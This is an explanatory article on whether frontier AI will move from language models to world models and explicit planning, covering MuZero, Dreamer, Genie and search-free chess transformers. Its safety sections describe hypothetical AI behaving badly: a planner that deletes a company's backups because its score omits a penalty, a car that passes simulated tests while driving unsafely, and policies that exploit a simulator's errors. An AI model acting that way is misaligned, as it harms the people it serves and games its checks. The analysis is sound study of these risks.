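# Will frontier AI move from language models to world models and explicit planning?

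## Language models, world models and planners

A world model is a learned component that predicts what will follow from a given state and action. A planner uses such predictions to compare courses of action before committing to one. The leading general AI systems of 2026 are language models, which are networks that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. This training does not require a separate world model or planner.

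Researchers disagree about whether the recipe will last. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila regard world models as essential, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sets out at length the usual complaint that language models work on text tokens, have little grounding in physical space and keep no persistent representation of the state of the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a different view in 2023, when he described training a large language model as simply "learning a world model", according to Mint.

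The dispute matters for safety as well as engineering. A planner chooses an action because of the outcome it predicts, whereas a language model, at least at the start of its training, produces an action because people in similar situations wrote something like it.

### How a language model acts

Every agent, whether a person, a robot or a program, acts in the same loop. As World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) describes it, the agent takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a partial observation of that state before acting again. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions and the task g.

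A language model fits this definition almost exactly. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. If the text contains a task and a record of what has happened so far, the continuation can be a command to run, a button to click or a message to send. A program outside the model executes the command and adds the result to the text.

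The model first learns its probabilities by imitation. Training raises the probability of whatever the people in the data did next, which for recorded actions means maximizing the sum of log π(a | h, g) over all the examples. Engineers call this behaviour cloning. As Zhu points out, the result approximates the mixture of everyone who contributed to the data, and the objective measures agreement with them, not reward. Imitation therefore has no explicit mechanism for doing better than the demonstrators. The system can also drift, because a small mistake can lead it into a situation that the data hardly cover, where another mistake is more likely.

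Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and raise the probability of the text that led to high scores. The score often comes from a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, which checks whether an answer is correct. A reasoning model is a language model trained this way to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts.

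### What "world model" means

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best before acting. He added that the model need not look like the thing it models. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is a set of pulleys on levers, but it reproduces the rise and fall of the water.

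In the modern notation that Zidan and colleagues use, a world model is a learned estimate of p(s′, o′, r | s, a). It takes a state s and an action a and gives a probability for the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back in with another action produces a rollout, which is a simulated sequence of steps. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a model more broadly as anything the agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions.

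People now use the term for at least three things.

The most visible kind of world model is the video generator. Google's Project Genie, which Google calls a world model, turns a picture or a line of text into a scene that a user can walk around in. World Labs, the company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, calls such systems "renderers" because they produce what a viewer would see. A city that looks flawless from a drone may not work when someone tries to drive through it. Opinions differ on which video generators count as world models. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, excludes generators of fixed clips, such as OpenAI's Sora, because users cannot ask them what would have happened under a different action. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) similarly requires that a world model's predictions support control, planning, simulation, evaluation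 or the generation of training data.

A second use covers predictors built for control. These usually predict a latent state, a learned numerical summary of the situation that people cannot read directly, rather than an image. Leaving out detail saves computation, but the summary must keep whatever matters for choosing well. In an extreme case that Zhu describes, the network summarizes every situation as the same constant, so it predicts its next summary perfectly but the prediction is useless.

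The third use refers to knowledge inside a language model. We can expect some such knowledge to come from training on sequences. Suppose a network is trained on records of people at work, each written as a task followed by alternating observations and actions, and learns to predict each item from those before it. Learning to predict the next action gives it a policy, and learning to predict the next observation gives it p(o′ | h, a, g), which is a world model. Zhu uses this example to show that one training objective can supply both a policy and a world model, but adds that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate forecasts in unfamiliar conditions.

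Experiments have found evidence both for and against world models in language models. In 2023 researchers examined a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Mint reports that they found the state of the board represented inside the network, down to the colour of individual pieces, and could edit it. A team from Harvard and MIT tested a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed, which Quanta Magazine interprets as a sign that the model had learned a patchwork of local rules rather than a coherent map. Both experiments used narrow models, so neither settles what a frontier system contains. They do show that a network can have a world model for some of its behaviour but not all of it.

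When comparing planners with language models, the functional sense of "world model" is the one that matters. In this sense, a world model is a component that predicts what follows from a state *and an action*, and the system uses those predictions when it chooses or learns what to do. A steerable video generator qualifies if someone trains a robot in it. Knowledge within a language model qualifies to the extent that the model uses it to predict results.

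### Planning before each action and planning during training

A planner needs three parts: a world model to predict results, a score to rate them, and a search that generates candidates and keeps the best. In Zhu's example, a machine evaluates sequences of H actions by predicting the latent state at the end of each, and looks for the sequence that minimizes the expected distance between that state and the goal. It carries out only the first action, observes what happened, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and the replanning stops errors in the model from accumulating. When predicting all the way to the end would take too much computation, the planner can stop earlier and use a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state.

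The word "planner" is used loosely. World Labs applies it to anything that outputs actions for a goal, including vision-language-action robot models. Several of these models learn by copying demonstrations and choose actions without comparing alternatives.

Sutton and Barto also define planning broadly, as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. This includes planning at decision time and planning during training. In the first, the system compares predicted results before each choice, as a chess program does. In the second, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls background planning, the policy improves through experience simulated by the model and afterwards acts directly, much as a pilot rehearses an emergency in a flight simulator and then handles the real one by drill.

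Planning at decision time requires computation at every step, but a change in the model or the goal takes effect at the next choice. A policy trained in simulation is fast, but it keeps the errors it learned from the simulator until someone retrains it.

An agent designed without a world model may still plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error, with no explicit world model. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

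To test the first condition, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the network's internal activity whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. For the second, they watched plans develop and saw the agent drop an appealing route that turned out to be infeasible and build a longer one. For the third, they altered the plan inside the network, and the agent's behaviour changed to match. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, the second condition, is the weakest of the three because it rests largely on worked examples. The task, set on an eight-by-eight grid, is also very different from office work. Still, a network can evidently learn to look ahead without a component designed for it.

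### Displacement, addition and absorption

If planning does become more important in frontier systems, it could arrive in three ways.

Displacement is the outcome in which the leading general systems no longer use a language model to choose actions. Such a system might still use a language model as an interface, and LeCun has suggested that an AI could use one to interact with a world model. A system still counts as displacement if its planner chooses the actions and the language model handles the conversation.

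Addition means that a separate world model or search procedure runs alongside the language model. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) cites two early versions, WebDreamer and WebEvolver, which give a web-browsing agent a simulator that predicts how a site will respond. The simulator improves the agent's deliberation, but it requires extra computation and may not match the agent's policy.

In absorption, the language model learns to predict and plan internally, and no separate planner remains. From the outside this may look like no change, because the product is still a language model. Absorption is also the hardest of the three outcomes to verify because, as the Sokoban study shows, researchers have to examine the network's internals.

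### Consequentialist systems

AI safety researchers use "consequentialism" to mean a way of selecting actions, rather than the moral view that results make an act right or wrong. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, breaks it into four abilities: predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions predicted to lead to highly ranked ones, and outputting those actions. When outcomes are uncertain, the system needs numbers it can average, not just a ranking. These abilities closely match the planner's model, score and search. A chess program that looks far ahead is a consequentialist, but only within chess.

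Other systems only behave as if they chose actions for their results, and Arbital calls them pseudoconsequentialist. A program that has learned the video game Pong may repeat what won before without forecasting what happens if it moves the paddle. Natural selection also produced web-weaving spiders without any forecast. When the environment changes, a system that forecasts can change course as soon as its model reflects the change, whereas natural selection did not immediately adjust when humans began to use birth control.

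By this standard, a policy trained through simulated practice is pseudoconsequentialist when it acts, unless it has learned to forecast internally, as the Sokoban agent has. Arbital argues that an AI that imitates people must also represent their thinking about consequences somewhere, and there is a theorem that sufficiently general agents contain world models. Consequentialism therefore comes in degrees, and the useful question about a system is how much of its behaviour depends on predicted outcomes.

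### An imitator and a planner

An example with invented numbers shows why the degree matters. A software agent has to free space on a company's nearly full server, and it has three options. Compressing old logs frees 40 gigabytes. Moving files to an archive frees 100 gigabytes but fails one time in ten, so it frees 90 on average. Deleting the backups frees 200. A sound score gives one point per gigabyte freed and subtracts 500 if the backups are gone. A faulty score leaves out the subtraction.

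| Action | How often people take it | Sound score | Faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Move files to the archive | 39% | 90 | 90 |
| Delete the backups | 1% | −300 | 200 |

The imitator picks each action as often as people do. Under the sound score it averages 0.60 × 40 + 0.39 × 90 + 0.01 × (−300), or about 56 points. The planner compares the three predicted scores, moves the files every time and averages 90, which is a good argument for planning.

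With the faulty score, the planner deletes the backups in every run, losing 300 points each time by the sound score. The imitator does not use a score, so it still deletes them in only about 10 of 1,000 runs. The planner's forecast was right and its search missed nothing, but the designers had forgotten to penalise deleting the backups. Arbital calls this kind of result an unforeseen maximum. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the contrast between planners and imitators to argue that we should expect capable planners to behave ruthlessly.

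An error in the world model can do the same damage even when the system gets a perfect test score. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car trained in a simulated city where wet roads are less slippery than real ones. The car learns to drive too fast in the rain but still passes its tests, because they run in the same simulation.

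The imitator is only statistically safe. If it chooses deletion 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of deleting at least once over 100 independent choices. Today's language models are also not pure imitators. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards the score but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, with the penalty weighted by β. The best policy under that rule multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Even without a planner, the faulty score raises the share of deletions from 1% to about 13% at β = 50, and to about 85% at β = 20, where the penalty is weaker.

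Four questions locate a system between these two extremes.

1. Where does the system predict results? It may do so in a separate world model, inside the language model, or nowhere at the time of acting.
2. What scores the predicted results? The server example turned entirely on a missing 500 points. Real systems use game rules, verifiers, learned value functions and human ratings, and these leave very different gaps.
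3. How many options does it compare? Let the imitator propose candidates and let the faulty score choose among them. With 4 proposals, deletion is on the list about 4% of the time. With 100 it is there 63% of the time, and the score picks it whenever it appears.
4. How far ahead does it look? An hour after the deletion the server is running well. The harm arrives on the day a disk fails, and a planner whose rollouts stop short of that day will not count it, even if its score would have.

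## MuZero and tree search over a learned model

MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans with a world model it has learned from experience. Its predecessors needed to be given the rules. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, relied on a perfect simulator to compute the position that would follow each move it considered. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced that simulator with a neural network. MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record for the average score on 57 Atari video games, where earlier planning programs had performed poorly.

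MuZero has the three parts of a planner (a model, a score and a search), and researchers can switch off each one separately, which makes it a good system for measuring what planning contributes.

### Three functions and a tree

MuZero's model consists of three learned functions.

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state, s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari the observations are the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
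- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value, (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

The program uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search. The current situation is the root of the tree, each branch is an action, and the tree grows by one node per simulation. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides a simulation into four phases. In selection, the program follows the most promising branches from the root until it reaches an action it has not tried there. In expansion, g predicts the reward and state that would follow. In evaluation, f estimates the value of the new state. In backup, the program adds the rewards along the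 path to that value, discounting whatever comes later, and updates the average result of each action on the path.

Selection does most to determine where the computation goes. In state s, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a)) · [c₁ + ln((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s,a) is the probability the policy gave a before the search, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken a, and ΣN is the total for all actions in that state. The constants c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652 control the weight given to P(s,a). Even after 800 simulations the logarithm adds only about 0.04, so the square bracket is close to 1.25. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The rest is a bonus for actions to which the policy gave a high probability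 and which the search has rarely visited.

Suppose a search in a board game has run 16 simulations over three moves, scoring a certain loss as 0 and a certain win as 1. The numbers are invented.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

B's bonus is 0.30 × √16 / (1 + 5) × 1.25 = 0.25. B has the highest total, so the next simulation follows B, although the policy preferred A. Suppose this simulation reaches a strong reply and the network rates the resulting position as a certain loss. B's average drops to (5 × 0.60 + 0) / 6 = 0.50 and its total to 0.72. The simulation after that follows A, whose total is now 0.78.

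When the simulations run out, MuZero chooses its real move according to how many visits each move received. If the search stopped here, A would have 10 visits (59%), B would have 6 (35%) and C would have 1 (6%). After the move, MuZero searches again from the new position.

### Search results as training targets

MuZero also trains its policy on those percentages. The policy had given the three moves 60%, 30% and 10%, and training pushes it towards 59%, 35% and 6%. With 800 simulations, the correction can be much larger.

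For each training example, MuZero takes a position from a stored game, computes its latent state, and applies the dynamics function to the next five actions that it really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets. The target for the reward r is the reward u that the game gave. The target for the policy p is the search's visit shares, π. The target for the value v is a number z, which in board games is the final result and in Atari is the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows them. The network adjusts its weights θ to reduce

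Σₖ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

where each ℓ measures one mismatch, the sum runs over the steps from k = 0 to 5, and the last term discourages large weights.

A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to copy. This loop stalls if the search is too weak. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which covers training with limited compute, warns that small searches may mostly repeat the network's initial preference, producing many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

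*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes MuZero as planning at decision time, and MuZero does search before every move. It also plans during training, because the same searches train its policy.

### What the model leaves out

MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, not the next frame or board position. Its latent state can therefore drop anything that does not affect those predictions, such as background scenery in a video game. Under this principle, called value equivalence, the total reward along an imagined sequence of actions should match the total along the same sequence in reality. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. MuZero does not need to detect the end of a game during search, which can continue past checkmate because the network is trained to keep predicting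 the same value.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, reducing MuZero's training error also makes its model value-equivalent for the policy that collected the data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested the model on other behaviour and found that its value predictions were worse for action sequences the data-collecting policy was less likely to choose. This held across environments and stages of training. In ordinary play, the policy term in the selection formula keeps the search near actions the policy is likely to choose. A planner that used such a model to judge a novel plan would be relying on it where it is least accurate.

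### How much of the strength comes from search

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search added to AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. In a tournament, the full program, searching for five seconds per move, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so a lead of 2,130 leaves the weaker player with practically no chance.

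The bare network was still a strong player. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and human game records to defeat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. The network had learned from the search results of 29 million games, so the 2,130 points measure what search adds during play and exclude what it contributed in training.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these contributions by removing search from different parts of MuZero. The eight test tasks were Go on a small 9×9 board, Sokoban, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man and the control of three simulated bodies. Scores were scaled so that an untrained policy got 0% and the complete MuZero got 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute its training targets, had a median score of 46.7%. Using the full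 search for training targets raised this to 68.5%. Using it only to choose moves during training gave 66.7%, because better moves led to more useful experience. Doing both gave 90.3%, even though this version played its test games from the policy alone, without search. Search at test time added the remaining ten points, roughly, and only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a pendulum-swinging task, gained strongly from it.

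More planning could also hurt performance. Increasing the number of simulations at test time to 625 lowered the median score to 4.7 percentage points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the model compounded. Performance collapsed when the tree search was replaced with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn regardless of the policy. It also collapsed with a perfect simulator, so errors in the world model were not the cause. The value function was probably unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took. In new Pac-Man mazes, search with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, but training directly on those mazes would have helped much more.

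The results show a policy absorbing search on a small scale. MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy, and its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari policy had internalised the benefits of search. In Go, where misjudging one reply can lose the game, MuZero kept improving up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times more than in training, so much of the benefit still came from running the search. The value of adding a planner to a capable policy therefore depends on whether the task is more like Atari or Go, and Hamrick and colleagues caution that many popular test environments may demand little sophisticated reasoning.

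### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to put all of the planning into the network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program rates every legal move with the network and chooses the one with the highest rating, without simulating any replies.

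The largest version, with 270 million parameters, earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers also ran a tournament, whose ratings can't be compared with those against people. AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, played in it both with 400 simulations per move and with only their value networks.

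| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2,711 |

Search adds 478 rating points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. But Leela without search is nearly as strong as AlphaZero with it, so a better network can replace a lot of search. Ruoss and colleagues advise caution in comparing the programs, which differ in their training and inputs.

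Every label used to train the transformer came from a chess engine that uses search, so the result does not show that chess can dispense with search. The search was done beforehand, and labelling took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. The transformer did not reach its teacher's level, and Ruoss and colleagues consider the method unlikely to outperform its teacher significantly. MuZero generates its own targets, so it has no teacher to limit it. The transformer also needed help to finish games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and fail to win, so the researchers had Stockfish check such positions and choose the move.

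Even without search, the program compares every legal move by its predicted result and picks the best, rather than imitating another player's choice. It does not represent the steps between a move and that result. The researchers also trained small models to copy Stockfish's chosen move, and these solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, against 83.3% for models that predicted the value of each move. The value models had far more labels to train on, which seems to explain most of the difference.

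### Why open-ended work is harder

The selection formula needs a P, an N and a Q for every available action. Atari has 18 actions and Go has at most 362. An agent writing an email can't list every option, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. Search over text therefore has to start from a sample of candidates, and it cannot choose a good action outside that sample. Robots have a similar problem because a joint can turn by any angle. *MiniZero* (2023) lists Sampled MuZero as an adaptation to such continuous actions. Zidan and colleagues describe another approach, TD-MPC2, which samples whole sequences of actions and compares their rollouts in latent space.

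The recipe also requires a reward that a program can compute. Researchers can sometimes reshape a problem to provide one. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* turned designing algorithms into a single-player game. The player starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers and subtracts simple pieces from it until only zeros remain, losing one point per move. Reaching all zeros guarantees that the algorithm is correct, and fewer moves mean fewer multiplications. There is no comparable test for a persuasive legal brief or a sensible business plan. With only a rough substitute, a strong search could fail in the same way as in the server example.

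Even an exact reward is of little use if the program never encounters it in practice, because the model then has no example to learn from. MuZero's median Atari score was about twenty times the human score, but it scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, where human testers averaged 4,753. DeepMind (2020) notes that good performance in this game requires extensive exploration.

MuZero also needed a great deal of practice. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. For each board game, it used 1,000 of Google's specialized chips just to generate practice games. Learning a model did not remove the need for these games, because MuZero searches inside the model but practices in the real environment. A variant that repeatedly re-analysed old games needed only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, though its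 median score was roughly a third as high. Even 200 million frames is far too much practice for a task in which each attempt takes a week or mistakes are expensive.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers are still extending MuZero and AlphaZero, mostly in games and simulators. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand parts of the search tree in parallel, and *MAPLE* (2026) adapts AlphaZero to games with hidden information.

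The original MuZero needed a separate network for each game, so the work most relevant to general systems trains one model on many tasks. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) first trained a successor called UniZero on eight Atari games together. It quickly mastered Pong, but on harder games such as Seaquest its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers attribute this partly to updates from the easy games overwhelming those from the hard ones. Their system, ScaleZero, sends different inputs through different parts of the network. On 26 Atari games, 18 simulated control tasks and 4 text-based games, it performed about as well as agents trained for a single task. ScaleZero broadens the method but keeps its main requirements, a simulator and a score for each task.

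Two studies found limits even where practice games are easy to generate and the reward is exact. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examined Connect Four and Chomp, for which researchers can compute perfect play. Standard AlphaZero learned strong strategies but often departed from perfect play, and the study notes that errors in the network affect the searches that produce its next training targets. *Searching for Primes* (2026) applied the same approach to a game whose solutions factor numbers. The network alone solved about 70% of small instances, and with tree search it solved all five that the researchers tried. On larger instances, the network got about 95% of individual steps right, which implies only about a 5% chance of completing a solution of some 60 steps (0.95⁶⁰).

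DiscoRL, a learning rule discovered by a program instead of designed by people, is a new competitor to MuZero on Atari games. Google DeepMind reports that it matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on several benchmarks.

### The four questions

1. MuZero predicts results in a separate learned model before each move. The predictions concern latent states, so an observer can see which moves the search visited but cannot read what the model expected the world to look like.
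2. Learned estimates of reward and value score the results, and both ultimately derive from the game's own score. In chess that score is exactly what the designers want.
3. The search can consider every action available at the root. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and concentrates them on actions that the policy favours or that have done well.
4. Training covers five imagined steps, but the search can go deeper and the value function extends the forecast. In board games it estimates the final result. In Atari each further decision multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a reward about 15 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one.

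## Dreamer, Genie and training inside a learned simulator

MuZero searches its world model before every move. Dreamer, a family of programs that Danijar Hafner and his colleagues have developed since 2019, instead trains an agent by having it practice inside the world model. The agent then acts on what it has learned, without searching. Larger simulators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, are based on the same idea, and their developers hope to use them to train robots and general-purpose agents.

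### How Dreamer learns

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a critic (its value function) and an actor (its policy), all of which learn while the agent plays.

The world model learns from recordings of that play. At each time step t it does four things.

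- An encoder turns the input xₜ, such as an image, into a latent state zₜ.
- A sequence model updates a running memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), using the previous memory, latent state and action.
- A dynamics predictor guesses zₜ from hₜ alone, without the new input.
- Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward, to predict whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the input.

The dynamics predictor makes simulation possible because the model can use its prediction in place of zₜ when no new image is available. Training moves the prediction towards the encoder's output and also, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's output towards the prediction. Taken too far, this would make the encoder's outputs alike for every situation. To prevent that, Dreamer ignores both loss terms once they are small and requires the model to keep enough information to reconstruct the input.

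Dreamer is trained to reconstruct its input. MuZero is not, and LeCun's JEPA programme deliberately leaves reconstruction out. In experiments that blocked different training signals from shaping Dreamer's latent states, performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting reward and value. Reconstruction needs no reward labels, so a model of this kind could learn from ordinary video.

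The actor and critic learn from what the researchers call imagination. Starting from a recorded situation, the actor picks an action, the world model supplies the next latent state and reward, and the two continue for 16 steps. The program never needs to draw the images. It then works backwards through the rollout to compute a return for each step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and cₜ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it ends. The discount γ is 0.997. The constant λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic's estimate. At the last step, the return is the critic's estimate, which accounts for the rewards expected after the rollout ends.

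In the simplest case, λ is 1. Suppose the critic values the starting state at 5, and a rollout earns no reward but ends in a state that the critic values at 8. After discounting, the return is about 7.6. This is 2.6 above the critic's estimate for the starting state, so training makes the actor's choices in that rollout more likely, whereas a return of 4 would have made them less likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying different actions.

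When Dreamer plays the actual game, it draws each action from the actor "without lookahead planning". It still uses the encoder and memory to interpret what is on the screen, but it does not simulate future steps or compare alternative actions. Predicted outcomes shaped its policy during training, so it is at least pseudoconsequentialist in Arbital's sense.

### DreamerV3 and the first diamonds

Reinforcement learning programs usually need careful adjustment for each new kind of problem. Hafner and his colleagues ran DreamerV3 with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. On 57 Atari games, it beat MuZero with a fraction of the computation. In the mazes, it trained on 100 million frames and outscored programs trained on a billion.

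Search kept an advantage when practice was most limited. With only two hours of play per Atari game, EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that runs a tree search as it plays, got the best results. It also resets levels early to get more varied data, so search may not account for all of its lead.

The best-known result comes from Minecraft, a video game set in an endless, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools, 12 items in all, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Earlier programs needed recordings of human play or a hand-designed curriculum. Every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, using one graphics processor for nine days. OpenAI's VPT, which learned from human play before practising, needed 720 processors for the same nine days.

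An agent counts toward this result if it found a diamond at least once in training, which is much easier than finding one in every game. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally, possibly because its memory is too short. DreamerV3 also used simplified controls, with single commands for crafting.

The agent reaches the diamond because the task also rewards the earlier items, each of which leads to the next. The people who chose those milestones supplied the long-range plan. The agent isn't aiming for a diamond at the start, because its discount factor of γ = 0.997 halves a reward's weight every 231 steps, or about 12 seconds of Minecraft. A diamond 24,000 steps away therefore has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰, which is effectively zero.

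### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

A half-trained robot that practises in a real kitchen will break things. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) therefore tested whether an agent could learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of play, recorded from contractors' screens, keyboards and mice.

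Training has three phases. First, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and actions. It starts each frame as random noise and cleans it up in four passes, while similar generators typically need 64 or more. This lets it run at 21 frames per second on one processor, slightly faster than Minecraft itself. The second phase adds a task to the input and trains the same network to imitate contractors who completed that task and to predict the reward. In the third phase, called imagination, the model generates rollouts from recorded situations. Learned reward and value estimates are used to score these rollouts, and training favours the actions that did better than expected.

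The team then tested several agents in 1,000 new games of 60 minutes each, starting from an empty inventory.

| Agent | How it learned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | Imitating 270,000 hours of web video, with actions labelled by a program | Sticks, 53% |
| Agent built on Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model | Imitating the contractors | Iron pickaxe, 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | Imitating the contractors, then practising in its world model | Stone pickaxe, over 90%; iron pickaxe, 29%; diamond, 0.7% |

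Dreamer 4 found only seven diamonds in a thousand games, but no earlier agent had found any after learning from recordings alone. The comparison with Gemma 3 is more relevant to the future of language models. Before any training inside the world model, an imitation agent that started from Dreamer 4's world model beat one that started from Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 had been trained with far more data and computation. Predicting video evidently taught the network things about Minecraft that general pretraining had not. Training inside the world model then helped most at the hardest milestones and also made the agent faster.

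Gemma 3 is far from the frontier, though, and its agent wasn't given the chance to practise in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how a leading language model would do with that chance. As with DreamerV3, people provided the overall plan, in this case a fixed list of prompts that led the agent from one item to the next.

To test the simulator separately, the researchers had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, in Dreamer 4 and two other Minecraft simulators. The player could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid. Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, compared with at most 1.6 seconds for earlier models, but a player who looks away for more than 9.6 seconds may look back to find a different landscape.

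The team also trained the model with most of the keyboard and mouse records hidden. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model achieved 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. When trained with actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world, it still responded fairly well to actions in the game's two other dimensions, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. If this holds outside games, developers could train most of a world model on web video and use a small amount of labelled data to adapt it to a particular robot. Dreamer 4 leaves pretraining on general internet video to future work.

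Others have since applied this approach to more simulated tasks. *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* provides a smaller, 250-million-parameter model of the same general design that covers 200 tasks.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Every learned simulator has errors, and training a policy inside one rewards it for exploiting errors that raise its score. The simulator's estimate of a policy π's value is Ĵ(π) = J(π) + ε(π), where J is the true value and ε is the error. Training selects for a high Ĵ, so it rewards a policy equally for a higher true value and for a larger error in its favour.

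Suppose that 100 strategies are each worth 10 points, and that the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The strategy with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 15 points but will still earn only 10. With only 10 strategies, the highest estimate would be about 13, so the overestimate grows as the search covers more strategies. When strategies differ in their true value, the search can choose a poor one that the simulator greatly overestimates over a good one that it estimates correctly.

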